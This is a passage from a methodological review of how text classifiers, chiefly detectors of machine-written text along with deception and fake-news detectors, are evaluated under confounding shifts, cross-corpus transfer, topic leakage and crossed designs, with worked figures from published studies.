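A detector trained at an alpha of 4 does better at 10 than at 4, because a stronger association makes more of the texts typical. Tan and colleagues explain their results by the distance between the test alpha and the training alpha, with higher scores when the two are closer. The formula implies instead that accuracy should keep rising beyond the training alpha as long as the association strengthens in the same direction.

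The results on SHAC fit this account. Ding and colleagues trained ordinary logistic regression on which words a note contains. Its average precision fell from 0.95 to 0.87 as more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, the source with few positives in training. When more of them came from Washington, which strengthened the association seen in training, the ordinary model outperformed the one that corrected for the source.

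The formula also shows that two test sets are enough to recover T and U, so a longer series adds little. In the table, accuracy falls by 24 percentage points while p falls by 0.6, so T − U is 24 / 0.6 = 40 points. Researchers could also report the four cell accuracies directly, and readers could use them to calculate the accuracy at any alpha. These accuracies are more informative than the series because they also show whether the errors are mostly false alarms on human-written medical texts or missed machine-written financial ones.

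Measures based on precision and recall do not reduce to an average in this way, because the cell sizes appear in both the numerator and the denominator of precision, and average precision combines many thresholds. At any one threshold, though, the detector still flags a fixed share of each cell, so precision and recall can be calculated from these four shares and the cell sizes.

### Why the score is nearly linear in log alpha

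Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to worst-group accuracy against log alpha for each of their three tasks in which the text's source was the confounder, using test alphas from 1/10 to 10. R-squared, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97.

The groups are almost certainly the two sources, so worst-group accuracy corresponds to the "worse topic" row of the table, not the constant "worst cell" row. Tan and colleagues calculate their metrics for each source and then take the worst. Sheng and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, explicitly define the worst group by the value of the confounder.

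Accuracy within one source is an average of the accuracies in two cells, with weights p and 1 − p, so it is linear in p. The lower of the two sources' accuracies can bend once, where the other source becomes the worse one. In the table, this happens at an alpha of 2.5.

Plotted against log alpha, p follows an S-shaped curve that is almost straight for alpha between 1/10 and 10. A straight line fitted over this range has an R-squared of about 0.99. Any classifier that does clearly better on typical than on untypical texts should therefore show a nearly linear relation by arithmetic alone, so the relation is not specific to BERT or to provenance. The observed R-squared values are somewhat lower, probably because each of the five seeds produces a different model and because the test sets are small (about 430 notes for drug abuse and 340 for deaths in hospital).

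The informative part of the fitted line is its slope, which is about 0.46 × (T − U) per tenfold increase in alpha over this range. A classifier that did equally well in all four cells would have a slope of zero, and the two-cue detector, with T at 95% and U at 5%, would have a slope of about 0.42.

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers fit such a line before deployment and then estimate performance from the alpha of incoming data. Calculating that alpha requires labels for at least a sample of the new texts, and the estimate holds only if the distribution of texts within each cell has not changed.

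### Results of ordinary training

The next table repeats the previous section's accuracies on reversed data for the three tasks with source as the confounder, and adds the sample sizes and average precision. Each accuracy is followed by its standard deviation over five seeds. Average precision is calculated over both sources together and would be 0.5 for random scores.

| Task | Texts available | Texts used | Accuracy, worse source | Average precision |
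|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 4,405 | 2,162 | 83% ± 3 | 0.91 |
| Death in hospital, from clinical notes | 16,282 | 1,697 | 37% ± 6 | 0.48 |
| Hate speech | 51,847 | 6,996 | 51% ± 5 | 0.69 |

The cell formula helps estimate the model's accuracy on untypical texts, which make up about 80% of each source in the reversed data. If the model is at least as accurate on typical texts as on untypical ones, its overall accuracy of 37% at predicting deaths means that it classified between 21% and 37% of the untypical texts correctly. The range is 39% to 51% for hate speech and 79% to 83% for drug abuse. When predicting deaths, the model was therefore wrong about most patients who did not fit the pattern of their admission route, the confounder in that task.

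The confounder explains only part of this, because predicting deaths from early notes is hard. Even models trained on a balanced subset reached only 47% in the worse source. The ordinary models still ranked patients slightly better than chance within each source, with a mean average precision of 0.57, but no better than chance with the two sources pooled.

Larger models are not necessarily more robust. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations*, Ding and colleagues trained logistic regression on vectors from frozen language models. The classifier's average precision fell as the test alpha rose from the training value of 0.33. They fitted a line to these scores too, and a slope closer to zero means less dependence on the source.

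| Source of the vectors | Slope, clinical notes | Slope, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Word presence only | −0.024 | −0.041 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.040 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | −0.039 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.027 | −0.040 |

These slopes are for class shares of 0.48 and 0.44. The largest model did no better than one a tenth its size, and on the clinical notes neither did better than a list of the words present. The language models were not fine-tuned here, so the slopes do not measure how much fine-tuned versions would depend on the source.

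### In-distribution scores do not predict the fall

Earlier research often found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. Tan and colleagues looked for this pattern among their five runs per task and found no strong correlation. Runs with similar scores on familiar data differed widely on the reversed test.

The cell formula suggests why. Untypical texts make up 20% of an in-distribution test set and 80% of a reversed one. If two runs are equally accurate on typical texts but differ by 10 points on untypical ones, their in-distribution scores differ by 2 points and their reversed scores by 8. For the drug-abuse task, each source contributes about 216 notes to a test set, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the in-distribution difference would be no larger than that.

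Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the runs used different subsamples of the data. Still, when any test set is drawn like the training set, a stronger training association leaves fewer untypical texts in it, so the test provides less evidence about the cells that matter most after a shift.

### Summarising a shift curve

A shift curve plots the score against log alpha. Sheng and colleagues define four numbers to summarise the curve. They calculate these numbers from average precision, but the definitions work for any score between 0 and 1. The last column gives their values for the accuracy of the medicine and finance detector on all texts, with a training alpha of 4 and test alphas from 1/10 to 10.

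| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the reciprocal alpha | Score on the test set whose alpha is 1 divided by the training alpha | 0.63 |
| Absolute slope | Steepness of the straight line fitted to the score against log alpha (base 10), ignoring its sign | 0.19 |
| Area under the shift curve | Average score over the range of log alpha | 0.75 |
| Adjusted integral | Average absolute difference from the in-distribution score, plus 1 minus the in-distribution score; lower is better | 0.26 |

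The slope can mislead on its own, because a useless classifier also has a flat curve. Sheng and colleagues compared several methods for removing a confounder's influence from GPT-2, an early language model. One task was to predict deaths from clinical notes, with the patient's sex as the confounder. After training at an alpha of 0.2, one method had a slope of 0.010, but its average score was 0.526, barely above the 0.5 expected from random predictions. Another had a steeper slope, 0.225, but a higher average score, 0.565.

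The area under the shift curve avoids this problem but depends on the range of alphas. Widening the range on both sides of 1 gives more weight to extreme associations, which may never occur in use. A symmetric range also gives shifts that help the classifier the same weight as shifts that hurt it. In the example, the area is 0.75, the same as the accuracy on balanced data.

The adjusted integral adds less information than its definition suggests. If no test set yields a higher score than the in-distribution test set, the in-distribution score cancels out and the result is 1 minus the area under the shift curve. The result differs from this only when some test sets yield higher scores, because the adjusted integral penalizes the improvement. In the example, this accounts for the difference between 0.26 and 0.25. In 23 of the 30 results in the main comparison by Sheng and colleagues, the adjusted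 integral and the area under the shift curve add up to within 0.01 of 1.

Training in both directions is necessary with any of the four numbers. On the drug-abuse notes, one method scored 0.864 when trained at an alpha of 0.2 and tested at 5, but 0.581 when trained at 5 and tested at 0.2. The sources swap roles when the association reverses, and one may be harder to classify than the other. Tan and colleagues trained in only one direction and recommend that others test both.

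### Binary factors, known confounders and artificial shifts

The design usually handles a binary label and one binary confounder. If the confounder is topic and has ten values, there are 20 cells, and the rarest cell limits the size of the whole experiment. Several confounders at once cause the same problem. When Landeiro and Culotta varied two together in a set of Yelp reviews, they could not build datasets for some combinations of shifts. A continuous confounder such as text length must be divided into bands before alpha can be defined, and texts within a band still differ in length.

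The design also requires an accurate record of the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, study the case where a second classifier has to predict the confounder, such as a Twitter user's gender. Prediction errors make the confounder's association with the label look weaker than it is. In their illustration, the measured correlation is 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.8.

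In a resampled experiment, such errors instead make the actual shift smaller than the planned one. Suppose the recorded topic is wrong for one text in ten in every cell. A training set with a planned p of 0.8 then has an actual p of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which lowers alpha from 4 to about 2.8. The reversed test set has an actual p of 0.26 instead of 0.2. Accuracy falls less than it would under the planned shift, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

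Resampling by one factor also changes the distribution of everything correlated with it. The two hate-speech sources differ in how their texts originated, and probably also in vocabulary, subject and length. A fall in accuracy shows that the classifier relied on some difference between the sources, but not which one. If an unrecorded factor is equally strongly associated with the label within each source, that association stays the same in every test set, and the shift curve will not reveal it.

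Naturally occurring shifts can be smaller than simulated ones or just as large. Landeiro and Culotta trained a classifier to predict the party of members of Congress from their tweets, with health care as a confounding topic. The training tweets were from late 2013 and the test tweets from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between party and topic changed by at most about 0.4, compared with 1.6 in their simulations. Even so, the F1 score of ordinary logistic regression dropped from 0.785 where the correlation had not changed to 0.64 where it had changed most. Politicians may also have changed how they wrote about the same topics, so the changed correlation may not explain the whole drop.

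In their data from the Canadian parliament, the classifier predicts a speaker's party, and the confounder is whether that party governs. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the correlation went from 1 to −1. The older speeches contained only two of the four combinations of party and governing status, so resampling them could not have produced a test set for the change of government.

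## Training on one corpus and testing on another

Resampling can only use texts already in the dataset. Researchers train a classifier on one collection of texts and test it on another to see how well it performs on texts about new topics or from new writers or language models. The differences between the collections occur in real data, but researchers can't control how large they are, and several factors usually change at once.

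### What each design changes

A corpus for authorship detection often covers several domains, such as news and product reviews, and its machine-written half often comes from several language models, called generators. Researchers can leave one domain or generator out of training and test on it, or test on a different corpus.

| Design | What changes in the test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
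| Leave one generator out | The machine-written texts | Domains, human-written texts, labelling rule |
| Leave one domain out | Topic, genre, human writers, often length | Generators, labelling rule |
| Train on one corpus, test on another | All of the above, and often the prompts, the formatting, the class share and the labelling rule | Only the general task |

If only the generator changes, the human-written texts in the test are of the same kind as in training. The false-alarm rate at a given threshold then stays the same apart from sampling error, so any loss in performance comes from missed machine-written texts. This design tests how well a detector works on text from a newly released language model, but not whether it will mislabel a new group of writers' work as machine-written. Leaving a domain out of training can reveal such errors, but not whether topic, length or type of writer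 causes them. A different corpus may even use a different rule for assigning labels, as when Verma moved from news articles to the political statements in LIAR.

With any of these designs, a fall can come from a confounding shift, from text unlike anything in training, or from both.

Some studies narrow this down by changing one factor at a time. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) fine-tunes each detector on one generator's output, with one prompt and one dataset, and then changes only one of the three. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, trains on one of five domains and tests on all five, with the same generator throughout. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies texts that a person and a language model wrote together, controls the other factor less strictly. It mixes four generators in training when it changes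 the domain, and four domains when it changes the generator. Its training data is therefore more varied than that of *C-ReD*, so an equal drop in performance would mean something different in the two studies.

Reported accuracy also depends on how the threshold is chosen. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) reports separate matrices for five domains, four writing tasks and six generators. For every pair of training and test conditions, it uses the threshold that maximises recall minus the false-alarm rate on the labelled test texts. Its accuracies therefore exclude any loss that a user without labelled texts would suffer from a misplaced threshold.

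Changing the domain often lowers accuracy more than changing the generator. On FAID, RoBERTa lost 1 percentage point of accuracy on unseen generators and 21 on an unseen domain. When Shen and colleagues changed both together, it lost 26 points, slightly more than the two separate losses combined. However, FAID has only one unseen domain, essays for the IELTS English exam, while its training texts are student theses and paper abstracts. *SenFlow* (2026), a detector that labels individual sentences in mixed documents, also did worse on unseen domains, with an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.868 on unseen generators.

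### Ten held-out domains

The RoBERTa detector that Shen and colleagues tested performed very well on familiar data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected all the peer reviews written by GPT-4o, while Anchor, a detector designed for that benchmark, detected 63.5%. Two of the five generators in the peer-review test were absent from training. On MAGE, the RoBERTa detector matched a model that can process eight times as much text at once.

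Shen and colleagues then trained ten new detectors on MAGE, leaving out a different one of its ten domains each time and keeping the generators the same. The table gives each detector's results on the domain left out, and the last row gives the score of a detector trained on all ten domains.

| Domain left out | ROC-AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit debates (cmv) | 0.987 | 87% |
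| Scientific writing (sci_gen) | 0.953 | 72% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (squad) | 0.975 | 69% |
| Reddit explanations (eli5) | 0.957 | 66% |
| Technology news (tldr) | 0.933 | 63% |
| Descriptions of everyday situations (hswag) | 0.930 | 60% |
| Stories written to a prompt (wp) | 0.971 | 55% |
| Business reviews (yelp) | 0.945 | 51% |
| Five-sentence stories (roct) | 0.865 | 37% |
| BBC news (xsum) | 0.825 | 27% |
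| Average of the ten | 0.934 | 59% |
| None | 0.982 | 80% |

Recall at 1% false alarms falls much further than ROC-AUC, because it depends on the few human texts with the highest scores. It is also less precise. Each domain has at most 500 human test texts, so about five of them determine the threshold, and each detector was trained only once.

The detector trained without Reddit debates scored higher on them than the fully trained detector scored on MAGE as a whole. Reddit debates may be easy to classify, and BBC news may be hard even for a detector trained on it. Measuring the effect of leaving out a domain requires comparing each row with the fully trained detector's score on that domain, not its average across domains.

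Shen and colleagues pooled the detector's predictions for 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written texts from the held-out domains. For 99.4% of the texts, the detector gave a probability of machine authorship of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident predictions were correct. It gave 3,019 of the human-written texts, or 60.4%, a probability of at least 0.95.

These figures imply that nearly all the confident errors were human texts labelled as machine-written. About 3,080 of the 9,940 confident predictions were wrong, and 3,019 of those were for human texts. That leaves around 60 machine-written texts that the detector confidently labelled as human, or about 110 if the 69% was rounded up from 68.5%. One explanation is that the detector had learned what human writing looks like in the nine domains it was trained on, and labelled everything else as machine-written.

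The average ROC-AUC of 0.934 is compatible with this because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a human text scores 0.96 and a machine-written one scores 0.999, they are in the right order, but a threshold of 0.5 flags both as machine-written.

### How to read a matrix of corpora

Shen and colleagues also trained a detector on each of four benchmarks and tested it on all four. The fourth is MIRAGE, whose training set contains 500 human texts and versions of them that GPT-3.5 polished. Rows show the training data and columns show the test data. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC, followed by recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

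| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000 (99.9%) | 0.533 (3.4%) | 0.785 (34.0%) | 0.752 (26.2%) |
| MAGE | 0.931 (52.9%) | 0.982 (80.1%) | 0.718 (3.8%) | 0.787 (24.2%) |
| FAID | 0.949 (83.2%) | 0.551 (3.5%) | 0.997 (92.4%) | 0.828 (37.5%) |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 (89.1%) | 0.605 (11.9%) | 0.920 (4.2%) | 0.976 (78.4%) |

The diagonal contains the in-distribution scores. All are high, so each benchmark's labels can be predicted from its texts. A low score on the diagonal would make the rest of its column hard to interpret, because the task itself might be too difficult.

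Comparisons are safest within a column, where every detector is tested on the same texts. MAGE is hard for every detector trained on another corpus, with scores from 0.533 to 0.605, and peer reviews are easy, with scores from 0.931 to 0.995. This difference in difficulty explains the most lopsided pair in the matrix, in which the MAGE detector scores 0.931 on peer reviews and the peer-review detector scores 0.533 on MAGE. On both peer reviews and FAID, the MAGE detector scores lowest of the three detectors trained on other corpora, so the lopsided pair does not show that MAGE's ten domains and 27 generators teach a more general skill.

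Row averages can mislead for the same reason. Without the diagonal, the MAGE detector averages 0.812 and the FAID detector 0.776. The MAGE detector's average is higher only because it leaves out MAGE, which the FAID detector is tested on as an unfamiliar corpus.

The MIRAGE detector transfers best to each of the other three benchmarks, although it was trained on only 1,000 texts. Shen and colleagues used the larger version of RoBERTa for MIRAGE and MAGE and the smaller one for peer reviews and FAID, so model size may explain part of the MIRAGE detector's advantage over the last two, but not over the MAGE detector. Training on both versions of the same text may also help, because the topic is then the same in both classes.

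A corpus can be hard for detectors trained on other corpora because it contains kinds of text that those corpora lack. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output scores 0.725 on MAGE and at most 0.605 on every other corpus. On MAGE, it outperforms all three detectors trained on other benchmarks. Shen and colleagues attribute this to MAGE's inclusion of texts from language models of GPT-2's generation.

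Which direction of transfer works better can depend on the measure. By ROC-AUC, transfer from MIRAGE to FAID (0.920) is better than transfer from FAID to MIRAGE (0.828). But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector trained on MIRAGE finds 4.2% of FAID's machine-written texts, while the one trained on FAID finds 37.5% of MIRAGE's. The MIRAGE detector evidently gives most of FAID's human texts low scores but scores a few as high as almost any machine-written text.

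A bigger change in the data does not always cause a bigger drop in performance. Shen and colleagues tested the MAGE detector on four new datasets with text by GPT-4, so both the domain and the generator changed. Its ROC-AUC was 0.969, higher than the average when a single domain was left out of training, although its average recall over the two classes fell from 89% to 76%. On HC3, an early corpus of answers by people and by ChatGPT, the detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.988 and found 90% of the machine-written answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. It found only 80% on MAGE itself, so early ChatGPT text is probably easy to detect.

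Training on three benchmarks and testing on the fourth is another leave-one-out design. The best pooled detector scored 0.997 on peer reviews, 0.610 on MAGE, 0.828 on FAID and 0.868 on MIRAGE. It did slightly better than the best detector trained on a single benchmark on peer reviews and MAGE, clearly better on MIRAGE and clearly worse on FAID. Developers could not have known in advance which single benchmark would be best to train on, but pooling did not remove the problem of poor transfer to an unseen benchmark.

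### Matching length across two corpora

Researchers can remove a known confounder before they compare corpora. *Detecting the Machine* does this for length, because language models tend to write longer answers than people do. It matches each human answer with a machine-written one within 20% of its word count, so length predicts the label far less well. All the benchmark's results are for matched texts, so they don't show how much a detector would have gained from length without matching. Matching also leaves every other difference between the classes in place.

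The benchmark has two corpora, HC3 and ELI5. ELI5 combines answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with answers by Mistral-7B, a small language model. The table gives the ROC-AUC for five kinds of detector.

| Detector | HC3 → HC3 | HC3 → ELI5 | ELI5 → ELI5 | ELI5 → HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
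| Small convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| Decision trees using features of style | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |

In-distribution scores are a poor guide here to how well a classifier performs on another corpus. The convolutional network, which uses sequences of two to five word pieces, matches RoBERTa on HC3, but its score drops far more than RoBERTa's when the corpus changes.

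The benchmark also tested the HC3 detectors on answers from five other language models. On questions like those in HC3, RoBERTa scored between 0.976 and 0.993. On ELI5 questions, DeBERTa scored between 0.499 and 0.607 for all five models. The researchers attribute these low scores to the change of domain, but that explanation is doubtful because 16,153 of HC3's 23,363 question-and-answer pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Some other difference between the corpora, such as the formatting of the human answers, may matter more. DeBERTa also had numerical problems, so the researchers trained it differently from the other models.

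The distance between a generator's text and ChatGPT's, measured in DeBERTa's internal representation, did not predict how much performance a detector would lose. If anything, larger distances went with smaller losses, though only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. Text from the two Qwen models was closest to ChatGPT's and caused some of the largest losses.

### Topics that leak into the test

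The shared forum also makes transfer between HC3 and ELI5 a weaker test than it seems. About 69% of HC3's pairs come from a source that ELI5 also uses, so the writers, topics and style of explanation overlap. The benchmark paper describes removing duplicate questions within HC3 but doesn't describe checking for duplicates between the two corpora. RoBERTa's good transfer therefore shows mainly that it still works well when the generator changes.

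Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, use the term "topic leakage" for this kind of overlap, in which topics in the test data share information with differently named topics in the training data. For example, a detector may have learned that medical vocabulary indicates machine-generated text. If pharmacology texts in the test data have the same link with the label, this shortcut still works and the detector appears to have generalised.

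Their task is authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. The texts are fan fiction, and each topic is the book, film or game that a story builds on. When they drew topics at random and divided them into training and test sets, "X-Men: Evolution" could end up in training and "X-Men: The Movie" in the test. To avoid this, they choose topics that differ from one another:

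1. Turn every text into a vector with a language model, and represent each topic by the average of its vectors.
2. Start with the topic that is least similar to all the others on average.
3. For each remaining topic, calculate its similarity to every topic chosen so far, and multiply the mean of these values by the largest.
4. Add the topic with the lowest result, and repeat until there are enough topics.

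Multiplying in the third step penalises near-duplicates. If the set already has ten topics, one candidate might have a similarity of 0.9 to one of them and 0.2 to the other nine, for a mean of 0.27. Another might have a similarity of 0.4 to all ten. Using the mean alone, the method would pick the first candidate, although it nearly repeats an existing topic. Multiplying each mean by the candidate's highest similarity gives 0.24 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the method picks the second because its product is lower.

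With 70 topics, this selection reduced the highest similarity between a training and a test topic from 0.97 to 0.87. To measure how much topic helps, Sawatphol and colleagues built a model whose input is mostly content words, with the most frequent words hidden. Its overall score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 with random topics to 0.852 with selected ones. The score of a model that compares short character sequences hardly changed, from 0.927 to 0.926. Selecting topics also made the ranking of models more consistent between test sets, raising the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.92. With random topics, the order of the two best models depended on the sample.

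These effects are small, and the model that relies on content words still had a ROC-AUC of 0.950 after the selection. Writers probably return to similar material, so shared content words help link two texts by the same person even when the topic is new. Separating topics more strictly makes a test harder but does not guarantee that a model must rely on writing style to solve it.

Other kinds of leakage need other checks. Shen and colleagues kept all reviews of the same paper in one subset, and before pooling benchmarks they removed training texts that shared a sequence of 30 word pieces with a test text. This filter catches copied passages but not texts on related topics. In deception research, *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) keeps each participant's true and deceptive statements together in either the training set or the test set.

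MAGE also has related domains. The training data for a detector tested on BBC news includes technology news, and the training data for one tested on five-sentence stories includes longer stories. Results are still worst on these two test domains, so training on a related domain does not always make a test easy.

### Features that reverse

A ROC-AUC far below 0.5 means a detector consistently ranks human texts above machine-written ones, as it would if a cue's relation to the label had reversed.

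In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found such reversals in text that imitates a particular author. They took passages by seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and trained three language models further on each author's other writing. The models then continued each passage from its first 30 tokens. For a second set of texts, four larger models imitated bloggers, given one to three posts by each.

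Most of the detectors in the study need no training. They use another language model to measure how predictable a text is, since machine-written text is usually more predictable than human text. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, had a ROC-AUC of 0.990 on general texts by ChatGPT but 0.087 on literary imitations by Qwen3-4B. On the imitations, it gave the real author's passage the higher machine score 91% of the time. The ROC-AUC of a detector based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the language model is about the next word, rose from 0.264 to 0.762.

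Gao and colleagues looked for a feature that could explain this in the internal representation of GPT-2. Let v_G be the difference between the vectors of a machine-written and a human text in the general domain, and v_S the same difference for imitations. They searched for a direction w of length 1 that minimises

Σ (w · v_G) × (w · v_S)

The product is negative when the machine-written text lies on one side of the human text in the general domain and on the other side among the imitations. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix built from these differences, so it can be computed exactly. Across 45 combinations of generator and source, the gap between human and machine-written texts along this direction had a rank correlation stronger than 0.77 with the performance of six of the seven detectors. For the seventh, which is based on entropy, the correlation was about 0.6 with the opposite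 sign.

A search for the strongest reversal will find some reversal even in noise, but when Gao and colleagues repeated the search on 100 pairs of samples, the directions it found were fairly similar (average cosine similarity 0.55). They think the feature reflects how varied the text is. Ordinary machine-written text is less varied than human text, but the imitations can be more varied and less coherent than the original.

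Fine-tuned RoBERTa behaved differently, with a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on the general texts, 0.533 on the literary imitations and 0.648 on the blogs. Gao and colleagues suggest that it uses a broader set of features, which may prevent a complete reversal. The two lower scores could mean that its cues had disappeared, or that some had reversed and cancelled out the others.

A classifier can score below chance without a confounding shift. In this test, unlike in the resampling experiments, the machine-written texts had changed, so the cue would have reversed even if every cell had been the same size.

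### Deception detection across 14 corpora

Deception research has a much larger matrix of cross-corpus results. In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined 14 English corpora with about 164,000 texts in total, including reviews, opinions, court testimony and messages from strategy games. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each corpus and tested each model on all 14. Most models did best on their own corpus. In the three cases where a model trained on another corpus did better, the difference was at most 0.04.

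Transfer seemed to work best between similar corpora. A model trained on opinion spam, a set of real and invented hotel reviews, reached an F1 of 0.76 on the Boulder corpus, which contains reviews of hotels and electronics. In the reverse direction, F1 was 0.66. These scores should be compared with the F1 of a classifier that calls every text deceptive. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the deceptive share s, so its F1 is 2s / (1 + s). Half of the opinion-spam reviews are deceptive, which gives a baseline of 0.67, and the model trained on Boulder did no better than that.

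The baseline for the other direction is less certain, because the *UNIDECOR* paper is inconsistent about whether 451 of the 1,492 Boulder reviews are deceptive or truthful. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Boulder Lies and Truth* contains truthful reviews, reviews that state the opposite of the writer's opinion, and reviews of something the writer does not know. Velutharambath and Klinger count the last two categories as deceptive, so a deceptive majority is more plausible. If 70% of the reviews are deceptive, the trivial rule of labeling every review deceptive has an F1 of 0.82, which is better than the classifier's 0.76. If only 30% are, the rule's F1 falls to 0.46, and the classifier's score would be evidence of transfer.

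Class imbalance also explains the extreme values in the matrix. On Mafiascum and Diplomacy, two corpora of game messages, F1 was zero but accuracy was 0.77 and 0.95. A model that labels everything truthful would get the same accuracies, because 76.9% of Mafiascum and 94.9% of Diplomacy is truthful. The average Mafiascum document is also about nine times as long as RoBERTa's maximum input. Models did very well on Box of Lies, a corpus from a television game, but 80% of its statements are deceptive, so labeling every statement deceptive already gives an F1 of 0.89.

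In a separate analysis that avoids the problem of imbalance, Velutharambath and Klinger calculated how strongly linguistic features, such as the frequency of certain kinds of words, correlate with the label in each corpus. They found no feature whose correlation was consistent across all the corpora. For example, the word "I" and its variants correlated with deception in opinion spam (0.33) and, weakly, in one corpus of Amazon book reviews, but with truth in another (0.39). Either the type of lie or the way the texts were collected could cause such reversals. In opinion spam, for instance, the compilers commissioned the invented hotel reviews but not the real ones.

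Psychologists had already seen the same cue reverse between groups of people. *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 320 people in England each wrote a true and a deceptive statement. White British and other White European participants used fewer first-person pronouns when they lied, while Black African and South Asian participants used more. In three earlier studies that Papantoniou and colleagues review, people were also worse at detecting lies across cultures, with 49% to 51% accuracy, compared with 54% to 59% within their own culture.

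Later work has not found a model that transfers broadly. In 2025, Velutharambath and colleagues compared how several fine-tuned RoBERTa models represent texts from different English corpora by plotting each text's vector reduced to two dimensions. Truthful and deceptive texts were generally easiest to tell apart when the model had been trained on the same corpus. The exception was a corpus that defines deception by the writer's own beliefs, where the two classes did not separate clearly even when the model had been trained on that corpus. Such plots can distort distances and don't measure accuracy, but like the 2023 matrix, they indicate that what these models learn is largely specific to one corpus.

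## Crossing authenticity with a second factor

The deception corpora differ in topic, genre and collection method, so poor transfer between them has many possible causes. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a dataset that contains every combination of authenticity and one other factor, which statisticians call a factorial or crossed design. Unlike in resampling, researchers create texts for any missing combinations. For example, if a news corpus has no machine-written true articles, they can ask a language model to rewrite true articles written by people.

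Suppose the two factors are truth (real or fake news) and authorship (human or machine). A detector flags some share of each cell as fake, and two averages describe what it responds to:

truth effect = share of fake articles flagged − share of real articles flagged, averaged over human and machine text

authorship effect = share of machine-written articles flagged − share of human-written articles flagged, averaged over real and fake news

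A detector that classifies only by truth has a truth effect of 100 percentage points and an authorship effect of 0, and these values are reversed for a detector that classifies only by authorship. The two cells in each comparison differ in only one factor, provided that the researchers collected them in the same way. A crossed design can also reveal an interaction, which here means that the detector separates real from fake news better in one kind of text than in the other.

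### True and false text by the same machine

A language model chooses each word by the same procedure whether the sentence is true or false. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, argued that style can therefore show that a machine wrote a text without showing whether the text is false. Several detectors of the time treated all machine-written news as fake, which works only as long as nobody uses language models for honest purposes.

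The researchers' main experiment used CNN articles and questions about them. Grover, a language model trained on news, added an answer to the end of each article. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the others true or false. The researchers edited each article to delete the sentence containing the correct answer, so that the detector could not look it up. Because the annotators assigned the labels after Grover had written the answers, the same process produced both the true and the false answers.

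A detector fine-tuned on these texts separated true from false answers with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common class. Length accounts for some of this accuracy. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. A person given the same task had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. A second person, who could consult other sources, reached 0.84.

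When Schuster and colleagues replaced Grover's true answers with human ones, the detector's accuracy rose to 83%. The detector could now use authorship as well as truth to classify answers. But the human answers were phrases copied from the articles, while Grover wrote new sentences, so authorship may not explain the whole increase.

They also inverted statements in *New York Times* articles by deleting some negations and adding the same number elsewhere, where a negation was most plausible according to GPT-2. The detector's accuracy was 53% with two such changes and 65% with ten. Yet it was 95% accurate at recognising human-written articles that GPT-2 had extended by a single sentence. The two results are not directly comparable, because an added "not" is much shorter than a sentence.

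The question-answering experiment fills three of the four cells. It has no false answers written by people, so it cannot test the paper's further claim that people change their style when they write falsehoods and language models do not.

### Truth and authorship of news

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, covered all four combinations of real or fake and human-written or machine-written articles. Their main dataset, GossipCop++, has 8,168 real and 4,084 fake articles by people, mostly about celebrities. They used ChatGPT to produce 4,169 machine-written real articles by paraphrasing real ones, and to generate 4,084 fake articles.

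They then fine-tuned detectors on 15 mixtures, always with equal numbers of real and fake articles. Humans wrote all, half or none of the real articles, and machines wrote the rest. These three settings stand for the past, a transitional present and a possible future of news production. Within each setting, machines wrote 0%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 100% of the fake articles.

The table gives the larger RoBERTa model's results for nine of these mixtures. The four middle columns show percent accuracy in each cell, and parentheses mark cells that were absent from training. The last two columns are in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

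| Training data | Human real | Human fake | Machine real | Machine fake | Truth effect | Authorship effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human real, human fake | 84 | 78 | (80) | (85) | 63 | 6 |
| Machine real, machine fake | (85) | (44) | 86 | 100 | 57 | 28 |
| Human real, machine fake | 98 | (12) | (20) | 100 | 15 | 83 |
| Machine real, human fake | (29) | 92 | 95 | (4) | 10 | −77 |
| All except machine real | 81 | 75 | (19) | 100 | 38 | 43 |
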